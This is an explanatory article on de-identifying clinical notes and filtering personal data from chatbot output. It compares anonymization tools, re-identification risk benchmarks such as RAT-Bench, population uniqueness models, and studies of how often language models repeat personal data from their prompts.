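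The drug regulators' limit of 0.09 (9%) is not a good benchmark for the 0.34% figure either, because the limit applies to the most exposed person, while 0.34% is an average over all test patients. The study gives no separate figure for patients with rare histories.

Under HIPAA, an expert could reasonably call an average risk of 0.34% very small. That risk probably would not amount to "actual knowledge" under Safe Harbor either, since a guess that is wrong 293 times out of 294 does not identify anyone. The experiment is more useful as a way to judge risk in text. A hospital could train such a model on its own scrubbed notes, find the patients in the smallest groups and have someone read their notes before release.

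### Listed items that the software misses

The causal argument assumes that scrubbing removes everything on the list. In practice it does not, and the number of misses depends heavily on where the notes come from. Moore and colleagues compared six tools on notes from several hospitals. Four of them found the following shares of the names in three of the collections:

| Tool | Boston nursing notes | Toronto radiology reports | Hamilton radiology reports |
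|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a trained language model | 39% | 14% | 63% |
| PyDeID, rules and dictionaries | 97% | 57% | 93% |
| PhysioNet deid, rules and dictionaries | 97% | 50% | 68% |
| Philter, rules and dictionaries | 68% | 56% | 74% |

Both 97% tools were developed with notes from the same Boston hospital, while RoBERTa was trained on a different set of US records. The Boston column therefore doesn't show that dictionaries are better than trained models. In the Toronto reports, which came from a children's hospital, these tools also missed about half the names.

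Only 22 of the 228 name words in the Boston notes belonged to patients. Another 138 belonged to health care staff, whom Safe Harbor allows a hospital to name, and 68 belonged to relatives or other representatives. Because a missed name may not be a patient's, the overall percentages do not show how many patients a tool would expose.

Trained models can also work well on records from another country. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested another RoBERTa model, trained on the same type of US records, on 3,650 radiology and tissue reports from a UK hospital group. It found 98% of the names. Some of the reports followed templates, and nearly all the names belonged to staff.

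Newer tools miss fewer identifiers when they combine methods. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, added a language model running on the hospital's own hardware to fixed patterns and a clinical NER model. On half of the Boston nursing notes, the combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers, but about 46% of the passages it flagged were not identifiers, so it also removed harmless text. Philter found 91% of the identifiers in the same notes, but only 7% of what it flagged was correct. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 33%. Asking the language model to check its own work made the results worse. In an earlier test, it rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers on second review.

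Locations are especially hard to detect. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested four large language models on 1,381 varied notes from Stanford, and none found more than 66% of the locations. They also trained a smaller model for hospitals to run locally, which found 79% of the hospital names in notes from Stanford but 39% in an older collection from elsewhere. A reader can learn more from a single missed neighborhood than BERT could infer from an entire scrubbed note.

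### Errors in the answer key

All these percentages depend on a gold standard, a set of notes in which people have marked the identifiers by hand. If the annotators miss an identifier, a tool that finds it is marked as raising a false alarm, while a tool that also misses it isn't penalized. In Kuo and colleagues' study, every disagreement between the clinicians who marked the records arose because one of them had missed an identifier.

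In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers, and language models then flagged 414 more. An expert reviewed 49 of these, covering 22 terms, and judged them all to be real identifiers. Most were local names that an outsider might not recognize, such as "TCH" for the hospital, codes for operating rooms, and the name of a building.

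The researchers marked these 22 terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes with the most disagreements, which added 227 identifiers. On the same notes and with the same instructions, the best model's recall fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. This drop overstates the problem for typical notes, because the researchers chose the ten worst and took the candidates from the models' own output. But it also means a published recall of 97% or 99% may be too high by an unknown amount.

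Even an accurate recall figure can mislead, because a tool with high recall can still leave listed identifiers in many notes. The annotators marked about 55 identifiers per note, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 211 in all, or about two per note. If misses were independent, a tool with 96% recall would remove every identifier from only about 11% of such notes (0.96^55). Misses tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher.

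Palacios and colleagues reduced the misses by adding the hospital's own kinds of identifier to the model's instructions. This recovered 48 of the 61 local identifiers that the model had missed, but the researchers wrote the new instructions after studying its errors on these same notes. A national list therefore needs a local supplement, and someone has to decide what goes into it. A hospital's abbreviation does not obviously belong there, because Safe Harbor covers identifiers of patients, relatives, employers and household members. Palacios and colleagues had to make a risk judgment to extend the list, and they argue that the abbreviation belongs because a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child.

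### Controlled access to notes

Before the NYU study, researchers already knew that missed identifiers and unusual life events could expose patients. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* describes several ways to reduce the number and effect of missed identifiers. A tool can look up each patient's name in the hospital's records and search the notes for it, which removed every patient name in one Australian project. A tool can also replace the identifiers it finds with realistic fake ones instead of blanks, so that any real name it misses is hard to tell from the fakes. In two studies, readers, including doctors reading their own notes, could almost never pick out the real names.

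The review estimates the remaining risk by multiplying the probabilities that a tool misses an identifier, that an attacker recognizes it as real, and that an attacker gets access to the notes. It judges the second and third to be close to zero in a secure facility, so the product is tiny. But this calculation covers only missed identifiers, so it omits the risk that someone recognizes the organ builder by his trade and triplets.

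The review's stronger argument is that a secure facility can stop attackers from bringing in other data. The NYU attack requires a list of named patients, which a facility can keep out by controlling what researchers import. The facility can also limit the data each project receives. Researchers in Edinburgh who studied a year of discharge summaries found that having several records from the same patient increased the risk of identification. Members of the public they consulted thought details such as children's ages should be shared only if the research needed them.

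The review also notes that nobody has reported harm to a patient from MIMIC-III, an earlier collection of Boston records that has been widely available for years. This is reassuring, though a successful attacker might have no reason to report the attack. But restrictions delay research, and some specialties, such as mental health, record much of their important information only in notes. Most researchers need statistics drawn from the text and rarely have to read it, so a facility can often run the extraction software itself and give them only the resulting table.

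Jiang and colleagues are far less confident in de-identification but recommend a similar policy. They want access rules that become stricter as the risk rises, regular audits of those who use the notes, and clear warnings to patients that de-identification reduces risk but does not eliminate it. They also say developers should treat any model fine-tuned on de-identified notes as carrying the same privacy risks as the notes, because it may have memorized them.

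## Anonymization tools scored by re-identification risk

Tests of clinical de-identification tools mostly report recall, the share of listed identifiers that a tool removes. Recall gives every identifier the same weight, although a missed date of birth usually reveals far more than a missed "she". RAT-Bench, which Krčo and colleagues released in February 2026, instead scores anonymization tools by the re-identification risk that remains in the text.

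An invented example shows how far the two scores can diverge. A transcript contains ten facts about a woman in a state of six million people, and two tools anonymize it:

| Tool | Facts removed | Facts left in the text | Other people expected to match | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | Date of birth, town of 6,000 people | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| B | 5 of 10 | Sex, citizenship, marital status, employment status, state | About 810,000 | About 0.000001 |

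Tool A has higher recall than Tool B, 80% to 50%, but it leaves in the woman's date of birth. If birthdays fall evenly over 80 years, one person in 29,200 has any given date of birth, so about 0.2 other people in the town should share hers. Someone who picks a match at random is then right with probability (1 − e^−0.2)/0.2, or 0.91, by the formula used for the organ builder with triplets. The details Tool B leaves in describe an employed, married female citizen. If half the state's residents are women, 90% are citizens, half are married and 60% have jobs, hundreds of thousands of people fit that description.

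### How RAT-Bench works

The researchers needed texts about people whose rarity they could calculate, so they started from individual records in a US census survey. They took nine indirect identifiers from each record: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. They then invented six direct identifiers for each: name, social security number, credit card number, telephone number, address and email address.

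For each text they drew five of the indirect identifiers at random and chose a person whom those five details would expose, with at least a 90% chance of a correct match. In most texts they also included one direct identifier. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote a transcript of a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting in which these facts came up. It wrote them in one of three forms:

| Form | Telephone number | State of residence |
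|---|---|---|
| Plain | 305-555-0198 | "I live in the state of California" |
| Odd | 305 euhm 555 0198 | "I've been in cali for as long as I remember" |
| Implied | Not included | "I usually catch the BART when going to work" |

(BART is the rail system around San Francisco.) The implied texts contain no direct identifiers, because people don't hint at their telephone numbers.

After a tool has anonymized a text, GPT-4.1 acts as the attacker and guesses each fact about the person. If it recovers a direct identifier, the risk is 1. Otherwise, a population model uses the indirect identifiers GPT-4.1 guessed correctly to estimate the chance of picking the right person out of the US population. A person counts as re-identified if the risk exceeds 0.2.

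That cut-off corresponds to a group of five, the minimum that NHS England and several other bodies recommend for k-anonymity. It is more lenient than the drug regulators' 0.09 and the 0.05 limit in humanitarian guidance that Krčo and colleagues cite. They found that moving the cut-off hardly changed the ranking of the tools.

The success rates are useful for comparing tools but are a poor guide to the risk in ordinary documents, because the researchers deliberately chose people who are easy to single out. They also assumed an attacker who already has a list of the population with all of these details, and nobody in the experiment looked up a name.

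### The population model

The model comes from Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. Let p be the probability that a random person has a certain combination of attributes, and n the size of the population. If one person has the combination, the probability that nobody else does is

uniqueness = (1 − p)^(n − 1),

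and the probability that an attacker who picks a matching person at random picks the right one is

correctness = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np).

If λ = np is the expected number of matching people, these are very nearly e^−λ and (1 − e^−λ)/λ. The second is the expression used in the examples above. Correctness falls to 0.2 when λ is about five.

Estimating p is the hard part. Multiplying the frequencies of the separate attributes gives wrong answers because attributes are correlated; widowed people, for example, tend to be old. Counting people with the exact combination fails too, because a small sample may contain one such person or none. Rocher and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that estimates how common each value is and, separately, how strongly each pair of attributes varies together. Fifteen attributes form only 105 pairs, so the model can learn from a small sample.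 They tested it on 210 populations drawn from five datasets. With 1% of the records, the model's estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average. When it gave a person more than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about 7% of the time.

For Governor Weld, the model gives a 58% chance that nobody else shared his birth date, sex and ZIP code, close to the 62% that Barth-Jones's population count implies. The chance of a correct match is higher, at 77%, because an attacker with two candidates still has an even chance of choosing the right one. If the hospital file had also recorded that Weld had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

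The paper is best known for the claim that 15 demographic details would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, though the underlying calculation covers Massachusetts. Critics objected mainly to the word "re-identify". In Clinical Research News' *Is Anonymized Data Secure?* (2019), one expert argued that the study measured what European law calls singling out, or isolating one person's record without necessarily learning whose it is. Another thought it overstated what a malicious person could do, presenting a "doomsday scenario". An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had made a similar complaint about an earlier study, which found that four credit card purchases made 90% of customers unique. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that only genuine researchers with a defined purpose can use the medical data in question.

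The critics are right that 99.98% is not the success rate of any attack, since few people outside government or the data trade have a list of names with all 15 details. But Rocher and colleagues were answering a different objection, which Barth-Jones and others raise about incomplete data. That objection fails if the combination of details is almost certainly unique in the whole population, whether or not an attacker has the names.

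Later work has moved closer to a complete attack. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes building an artificial population from the data, drawing a sample from it, and calculating how often an attacker who matches a sampled record to the population finds the right person. Here too, the attacker already knows the indirect identifiers.

### What the tools left behind

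Most of the 12 tools in RAT-Bench use either named entity recognition or a language model. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, and the company's commercial Azure service combine NER with fixed patterns. In another test, GPT-4.1 followed a short prompt that Anthropic publishes, which tells a model to replace all personally identifying information with "XXX". Krčo and colleagues report these shares of people re-identified:

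| Tool | Plain | Odd | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymization | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Each figure is based on 100 texts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. One NER tool scored 37% on the implied texts, worse than no anonymization.

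In the plain texts, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect ones. Of the indirect identifiers, the tools caught dates of birth best. They mostly left in occupation, education and marital status, which also fall outside Privacy Filter's eight categories. In the odd texts, the NER tools also missed many direct identifiers. Scrubadub, for example, left in an email address spoken with "at" and "dot". Language models did better, but GPT-4.1 missed a telephone number that someone had read out in words.

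The low rates for implied facts are due more to the attacker's limits than to the tools' protection. Even with the original text, the attacker, GPT-4.1, could infer enough to re-identify only 32% of people. It dates from 2025, and a stronger model would probably infer more. The researchers also tried GPT-5, but it often refused to guess.

A single missed identifier can expose a person, so longer texts are riskier. TEM, a tool that randomly replaces words with similar ones, exposed 33% of people when each text contained one plainly written direct identifier and 94% when each contained five. Presidio left 60% of people re-identifiable when texts contained nine plainly written indirect identifiers and no direct ones.

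### Over-redaction and other languages

Azure's low risk scores come partly from deleting harmless words. In one transcript it masked speaker labels like "patient", ordinary time references, and the letters "one" inside "honestly". Krčo and colleagues measure this damage with BLEU, which compares short word sequences in the anonymized text with the original and gives an unchanged text a score of 1. GPT-4.1 preserved much more of the text than Azure by BLEU, but the two were almost equal by ROUGE, a similar measure (0.923 and 0.928), so the size of GPT-4.1's advantage depends on the measure. GPT-4.1 also needs far more computing power.

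A short summary removes most of the re-identification risk, but also most of the text. GPT-4.1 followed a prompt from Anthropic's Clio system that asks for the topic of a conversation in at most two sentences, without personal details. The attacker then re-identified no more than 4% of people in any of the three forms.

Tools that rely on NER can fail badly in other languages. On 50 plain texts in each language, Presidio's rate rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while Azure and GPT-4.1 stayed within two points of their English results. Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, extended the benchmark to Malaysia, using census data from 2000 and local identifiers such as national identity and pension fund numbers. They also added newer tools:

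| Tool | Malaysian English: plain / odd | Malay: plain / odd | BLEU in Malay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40% / 50% | 52% / 28% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18% / 59% | 42% / 83% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with Anthropic's prompt | 21% / 24% | 20% / 37% | 0.92 |

Presidio destroyed most of the Malay text and still left many people identifiable. Privacy Filter kept the text readable but missed local identifiers in unusual forms. A fixed list therefore has to suit the country as well as the subject. Malaysian payment apps, for instance, can show the account holder's name to anyone who enters a mobile number.

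On implied facts in Malaysian English, several tools did much better than in the US version. Presidio reduced the rate from 35% to 2%. This may be because the clues were easier for software to spot. The original texts revealed so little to the attacker that Chew and colleagues rewrote 61 of the 100 by hand with stronger clues.

### Rewriting until an attacker fails

Robin Staab and colleagues devised an iterative anonymizer that tests its rewrites by attacking them. One language model tries to infer a set of personal attributes from the text and explains which words revealed them. Another model rewrites those words. The first model then attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats until that model can no longer infer the attributes or a set number of rounds is reached. The rewriting can generalize details as well as delete them. In one test, "Married life with Lisa" became "Life with others".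 Wen and Li describe two related methods. IncogniText rewrites a text so that an attacker infers false values for the attributes, and RUPTA also checks in each round that the text remains useful.

This comes closer to a risk judgment than masking does, because the test is what a reader can work out. But somebody has to tell the attacking model which attributes to look for. Krčo and colleagues ran the same method with four different lists:

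| List given to the anonymizer | Plain | Odd | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 identifiers in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Those 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| A random five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The method outperformed all 12 tools on plain texts when it had the right list. With Presidio's list, it did worse than Presidio itself, which left 41% of people identifiable, and much worse than GPT-4.1 with a one-paragraph prompt. The repeated attacks found only what was on the list. Ten unnecessary entries did little harm, so an organization that is unsure what to include is better off with a longer list.

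Even the 2% may be optimistic, because GPT-4.1 did the rewriting and served as the attacker both inside the tool and in the final test. A different model, or a person with local knowledge, might find clues that GPT-4.1 misses.

The list also affects simpler methods. When the researchers added all 15 identifiers to Anthropic's prompt, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 30% to 14% on a sample of 50 plain texts, but only from 18% to 16% on implied facts.

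The iterative anonymizer rejects a text if a model can infer anything in the categories C of the earlier formula. It does not estimate P(someone identifies a person) or compare that estimate with a limit. In the organ builder's case, the method would remove the organs because the benchmark's 15 identifiers include occupation. It would leave the triplets and the stiff-person syndrome, since family size and illness are not on the list. On the earlier assumptions, the expected number of other patients with triplets is 60/10,000, or 0.006, so he would remain unique. The method would also remove the patient's sex from a text even when the text fits half the country.

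### Counting what an attacker can still learn

Two other studies measure how much personal information survives anonymization, whether or not it would identify anyone. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces the SPIA benchmark, built from 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 synthetic online posts. Most such tests measure protection for one person per text, but SPIA covers all 1,712 people in its documents. A language model tries to infer up to 15 kinds of information about each person, from names to job titles, and the score is the share it fails to recover.

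An NER model trained on court judgments masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the indirect ones in the judgments, yet it protected only 33% of the information. This is the clearest evidence that a high masking rate does not guarantee protection. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the score gives a person's sex and passport number equal weight, a flaw it shares with recall, so the result is weaker evidence about identification.

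SPIA also shows that the iterative anonymizer protects less information in long texts about several people. With GPT-4.1, it protected 87% of the information in the posts, which average 260 characters, more than any other method. In the judgments, which are 15 times as long and mention about four people each, it protected 36%, while a single instruction to GPT-4.1 to redact listed categories protected 67%. The anonymizer's designers built it to hide the author of a post, so it concentrates on one person. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it protected 47% of the applicant's information in the judgments but 36% across everyone mentioned. It would have the same difficulty with a hospital note that names a patient's daughter, whom Safe Harbor's list also covers.

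Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, simulated an attack by an acquaintance who knows a few things about someone in a dataset. They split each original document into single facts, gave the attacker reworded versions of three, and used software to find the anonymized document that matched them best. A language model then judged how much of the original that document revealed. For patient descriptions from medical exam questions, they report that Azure's anonymization tool left 74% of the information exposed.

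That figure needs a baseline. The same attack on the original descriptions recovered 85%, so by this measure Azure removed little, but the scale does not reach 100% even for untouched text. Much of the 74% is also medical content, such as test results, which a hospital would want to keep. The share of descriptions that the attacker matched correctly is easier to interpret:

| Facts the attacker knew | Original text | Azure | Iterative anonymizer |
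|---|---|---|---|
| First three (often age, sex and main complaint) | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| Random three | 92% | 79% | 54% |
| Last three (often details such as test results) | 90% | 82% | 64% |

The iterative anonymizer protected people best, but it was less effective when the attacker knew the facts at the end of a description. Xin and colleagues attribute this weakness to the anonymizer's preset list of attributes. Their explanation is consistent with the RAT-Bench results, which came from a different kind of attack.

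None of these scores covers writing style. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers? (2026)* tested whether a chatbot provider could tell that two anonymous conversations came from the same person. In one example, an attack linked conversations held five months apart among more than 40,000 candidates. Several tools that rewrite prompts to protect privacy had almost no effect on such links.

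### Estimating the risk of each phrase

Norwegian researchers have tried to decide phrase by phrase what to mask. Their method begins with an NER model and a long list of terms about people, taken from the public database Wikidata, which together mark every phrase that might be personal. It then estimates how much each phrase adds to the risk, alone or together with others. They compared five indicators on court judgments and Wikipedia biographies:

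- how easily a language model could predict the phrase, since surprising details tend to reveal more
- a classifier that judges each phrase separately
- a model that labels the words to mask in a whole passage
- the effect on a model's predictions when the phrase is altered
- what a web search for the phrase turns up

The web search is the closest of the five indicators to an expert asking which outside sources exist. For the organ builder, it might find the newspaper story about the triplets. The classifier and the labeling model learn from hand-marked examples, so they inherit the annotators' judgment and oversights. All five indicators depend on the initial search for phrases, because a phrase it misses never receives a risk estimate. The list supplies the candidates and the risk judgment is used to decide among them, much as principles-based checkers use a minimum cell count. This could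 prevent over-redaction like Azure's, which removed the middle of the word "honestly".

### From documents to a model's answers

All of these experiments used finished documents, but the detection failures carry over to a model's output. Software that misses a telephone number spelled out in a transcript will miss the same words in an answer. The problem may be worse there, because a user can ask the model to spell the number out. A live output filter also has to run while the user waits, so several rounds of attack and rewriting are impractical for many products. A hospital could more easily run those rounds in advance, on the notes it plans to use for fine-tuning or retrieval.

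An answer of a few sentences usually contains fewer personal details than a 750-word transcript, so its re-identification risk on its own should be lower. Details can still accumulate over a conversation, as they did in Weatherhead and colleagues' simulation.

The population model is the hardest part to transfer. Krčo and colleagues could calculate the risk because they chose nine attributes that the census measures. No census counts people by rare disease, pipe organs or triplets, so a filter checking text about the organ builder would have to guess how many others fit the description, as the examples here have done.

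## Filters on a chatbot's output

Many filters on live chatbots run a similar series of checks on each answer. Presidio, the free tool that left 41% of people identifiable in RAT-Bench's plain texts, is a convenient example because Microsoft documents each step. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes "recognizers" that each look for one or more kinds of personal data using patterns, a trained model or both.

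### From a pattern to a score

The simplest recognizers use regular expressions, which describe the shape of a piece of text. An expression for US telephone numbers might require three digits, a separator, three more digits, another separator and four digits. A part number can have the same shape, so a match is only a starting point, and Presidio gives it a score between 0 and 1. Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* traces the scores for a sentence that contains a name, a card number and a telephone number:

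| Item | What found it | First score | Further evidence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | A pattern labeled "weak" | 0.3 | Valid checksum; "credit" nearby | 1.0 |
| Telephone number | A pattern labeled "medium" | 0.5 | "phone" nearby | 0.85 |
| Name | NER model | 0.85 | None | 0.85 |

The checksum is an arithmetic test built into card numbers. Starting from the right, the filter doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. In a valid number the total is a multiple of 10, and for the card in Microsoft's example it is 90. Only one random number in ten passes, so the test removes about 90% of accidental matches. But changing any single digit makes a valid number fail, so a filter that requires a valid checksum misses a card number that a model has reproduced with one digit wrong. Telephone numbers and US social security numbers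 have no check digit.

Presidio then reduces the surrounding words to their dictionary forms, so that "cards" counts as "card", and raises the score if one of them is a context word for the pattern. By default, it looks for single words, not phrases. Names have no fixed shape, so Presidio uses an NER model to find them, usually one from the open-source language library spaCy.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold, and Presidio discards anything that scores lower. At a threshold of 0.4, a match on the telephone pattern counts by itself, but a match on the weak card pattern needs further evidence. Microsoft suggests raising the threshold if there are too many false alarms, as can happen with driver's license numbers, which can look like any nine-digit number.

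Presidio's scores, like Privacy Filter's probabilities, indicate confidence that text belongs to a category, not the risk that it identifies someone. Microsoft defines the items Presidio looks for as text that can "directly identify an individual", so the tool isn't designed to catch ordinary details that identify someone in combination.

Presidio can log which pattern matched, which context word helped and how the score changed, so an auditor can reconstruct why it masked something. Microsoft warns that the log does not explain why Presidio missed sensitive data, which is what a privacy investigation usually has to explain.

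### Masking, blocking and text that the filter skips

Bedrock Guardrails, a filter from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, checks both prompts and answers. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in types of data that a machine-learning model detects, from names to Canadian health numbers. Developers can add regular expressions for other items, such as booking numbers, and decide what happens after a match.

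For each type of sensitive data, the customer can block it, mask it or just report it. Blocking replaces the whole answer with a fixed message, while masking replaces only the sensitive item with a label such as {NAME}. AWS suggests blocking for a chatbot that answers general questions from public documents and should not output personal data, and masking for summaries of customer service calls.

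The filter does not check everything the model outputs. When a model uses a tool, for example to write a file, the filter skips the text the model passes to the tool, so a customer's email address goes into the file unmasked. It also skips whatever the tool returns to the model. If the company using the filter has turned on logging, the log keeps the original prompt, and the filter's report of a match includes the unmasked value. Storing these reports creates another copy of the sensitive data.

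### OpenAI's detection model

OpenAI's Privacy Filter replaces the separate recognizers with one trained model. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the filter reads the whole text in one pass and labels every token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token is labeled either as background or as the beginning, middle, end or only token of an item in one of the eight categories, which gives 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 possible labels. The filter then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes it less likely to mask only half a name. The developer can adjust this step to mask more or less, but adding a category requires further training.

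Besides recall, tests of such models measure precision, the share of a model's detections that are correct. OpenAI reports 98% recall and 94% precision on a benchmark of synthetic text.

The filter did much worse on medical text in an outside test. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 benchmarks, including synthetic medical consultations, where its recall was 82% and its precision 32%. That is about two false alarms for every correct detection. Uppala counted a detection as wrong if its boundaries were off by one character, so the filter may have been more useful than it appears from these numbers. It did best on email addresses and telephone numbers and worst on people's names, even though it uses context rather than fixed patterns.

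### The Munich experiment

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested filters on text that models had actually produced. In March 2026, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, reported how often six models repeated personal data from their prompts and how many of those leaks different filters caught. They used invented data of 11 kinds, which they weighted by the harm a leak could do:

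| Risk | Kinds of data | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Name, sex, job title, company | 1 |
| Medium | Date of birth, IP address, MAC address, telephone number, email address | 3 |
| High | Credit card number, social security number | 9 |

A MAC address identifies a device's network hardware. The models were Claude Opus, OpenAI's o3, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Mixtral. In each trial, the researchers put one item into a conversation and then asked the model for it. For each kind of data, they ran 100 trials with a direct question and 100 with a request to reason step by step. A reply counted as a leak if the item reappeared anywhere in the reasoning or the answer.

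The models leaked the item in 52.3% of replies to the direct question and in 86.3% when they reasoned step by step. With reasoning, the number of email addresses Llama 3.3 leaked rose from 1 in 100 to all 100, and the number of social security numbers rose from 4 to 100. Claude Opus repeated no card numbers in either condition. The two requests also specified different output formats, so reasoning may not account for the whole increase.

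In a smaller experiment, the researchers limited how much five of the models could write while reasoning. The overall leak rate was 39% with no reasoning, 57% with a limit of 138 tokens and 67% with a limit of 1,035. Most models leaked about as much at the lower limit as at the higher one. The exception was o3, whose leak rate rose from 0% at 138 tokens, where its replies often broke off early, to 57% at 1,035.

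The researchers then ran four types of filter on the step-by-step replies:

- **Rules.** Patterns looked for things like the "@" in an email address or the 12 to 19 digits of a card number. There were none for names, sex, job titles or companies.
- **A word-frequency classifier.** This simple statistical model learned which words and word pairs are typical of text containing personal data.
- **GLiNER2.** This small NER model accepts category names in plain language, such as "full name", and marks matching text.
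- **A language-model judge.** A second language model read the reply and decided whether it leaked. The researchers tried both o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Claude Opus.

Adding up the detailed results for all six models gives these numbers of leaks caught:

| Kind of data (leaks) | Rules | Classifier | GLiNER2 | o4-mini judge | Opus judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (584) | 0 | 5 | 584 | 151 | 579 |
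| MAC addresses (559) | 559 | 223 | 460 | 328 | 452 |
| Email addresses (544) | 544 | 458 | 544 | 395 | 492 |
| Social security numbers (410) | 132 | 81 | 410 | 332 | 295 |
| Card numbers (251) | 251 | 7 | 251 | 213 | 246 |
| All 11 kinds (5,697) | 39% | 34% | 97% | 49% | 90% |

The o4-mini results include 47 fewer leaks in total. The rules caught every MAC address, email address and card number, but no names. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, they caught all 92 MAC addresses and all 89 email addresses, but only 13 of 50 social security numbers. The pattern for social security numbers required hyphens, and many of the numbers probably had none.

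The Opus judge was the least consistent. It caught every leak from Mixtral and all but four from Llama 3.3. In DeepSeek-R1's replies, it caught all 100 names but none of the 50 social security numbers or 100 IP addresses. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning hides the data in altered contexts. This explanation fits poorly with their definition of a leak, which required the item to reappear in full, and with the fact that simple patterns worked on the same model's email addresses.

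### How many clean replies GLiNER2 flagged

GLiNER2's 97% looks like a clear win, but a filter that flagged every reply would catch 100%. The detailed results do not list false alarms. They do give an F1 score for each kind of data, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall and F1 determine precision and therefore the number of false alarms. GLiNER2 flagged all 253 DeepSeek-R1 replies that leaked nothing. It flagged all 100 replies about card numbers, although only one contained the number. The rules flagged that one reply and none of the 253 clean ones.

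This probably also explains why the paper's summary contradicts its detailed results. The summary gives GLiNER2 a recall of only 56%. In the detailed results, GLiNER2 caught 98.6% of the leaks in Llama 3.3's replies, but the summary lists its recall there as 49.3%, which is the average of the 98.6% of leaks it caught and the 0% of clean replies it left alone. GLiNER2 did much better on o3, where it flagged only about 45 of 399 clean replies.

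The main measure in Ahrend and colleagues is a risk-weighted score, which multiplies the F1 for each kind of data by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. The weights add up to 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 37, so card and social security numbers make up almost half of the score. The best filter differed from model to model:

| Model that wrote the replies | Best filter | Score | Second-best filter | Score |
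|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Opus judge | 0.998 | GLiNER2 | 0.982 |
| Mixtral | Opus judge | 0.995 | GLiNER2 | 0.962 |
| Qwen3 | Opus judge | 0.964 | GLiNER2 | 0.882 |
| o3 | GLiNER2 | 0.933 | o4-mini judge | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus | GLiNER2 | 0.668 | Opus judge | 0.566 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rules | 0.637 | GLiNER2 | 0.619 |

GLiNER2 scored 0.841 on average, the Opus judge 0.741, the o4-mini judge 0.682, the rules 0.632 and the classifier 0.310. The researchers conclude that no filter was consistently best and recommend combining them.

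The ranking is unreliable where leaks are rare. The rules came first on DeepSeek-R1 because of card numbers, a category that had only one leak but carried almost a quarter of the total weight. Without that category, the rules' score falls to 0.52 and GLiNER2's rises to 0.81. Claude Opus leaked no card numbers, and the calculation gives every filter a zero for that category, so no filter could have scored above 0.76 on its replies.

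The case for combining the two methods is stronger. GLiNER2 missed 161 leaks, and 99 of them were MAC addresses, all of which the rules caught. A filter that flagged a reply whenever either method did would have missed at most 62 of the 5,697 leaks, or about 1%. It would also have raised all of GLiNER2's false alarms.

Several conditions made the task easier than it would be in a real product. Ahrend and colleagues told GLiNER2 and the judges which kind of data to look for in each reply, whereas a deployed filter has to look for every kind at once. The data were in English, each test was a single short exchange, and nobody tried to trick the filters. The tests also left out indirect disclosure through paraphrase or implication, so a reply that turned a date of birth into "she'll be forty next spring" would have counted as clean.

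### Speed and over-redaction

Rule lists are much faster than the alternatives. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, November 2026) timed four ways to remove personal data from résumés before a language model reads them. The same software could screen the model's answers. The comparison used 100 synthetic résumés with 900 personal items to remove and 600 business terms to keep, such as skills and employers.

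| Method | Items caught | Business terms kept | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 88.9% | 100% | 0.2 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 38 ms |
| Presidio for names, expressions for the rest | 100% | 100% | 30 ms |
| spaCy's NER for names, expressions for the rest | 100% | 100% | 13 ms |

All four methods also searched for the applicant's own name, which the system already had. The regular expressions missed the name of the person giving a reference in every résumé. A hospital's assistant could likewise search each answer for the name of the patient whose chart it has just opened, but not for relatives or other patients whose names it doesn't have.

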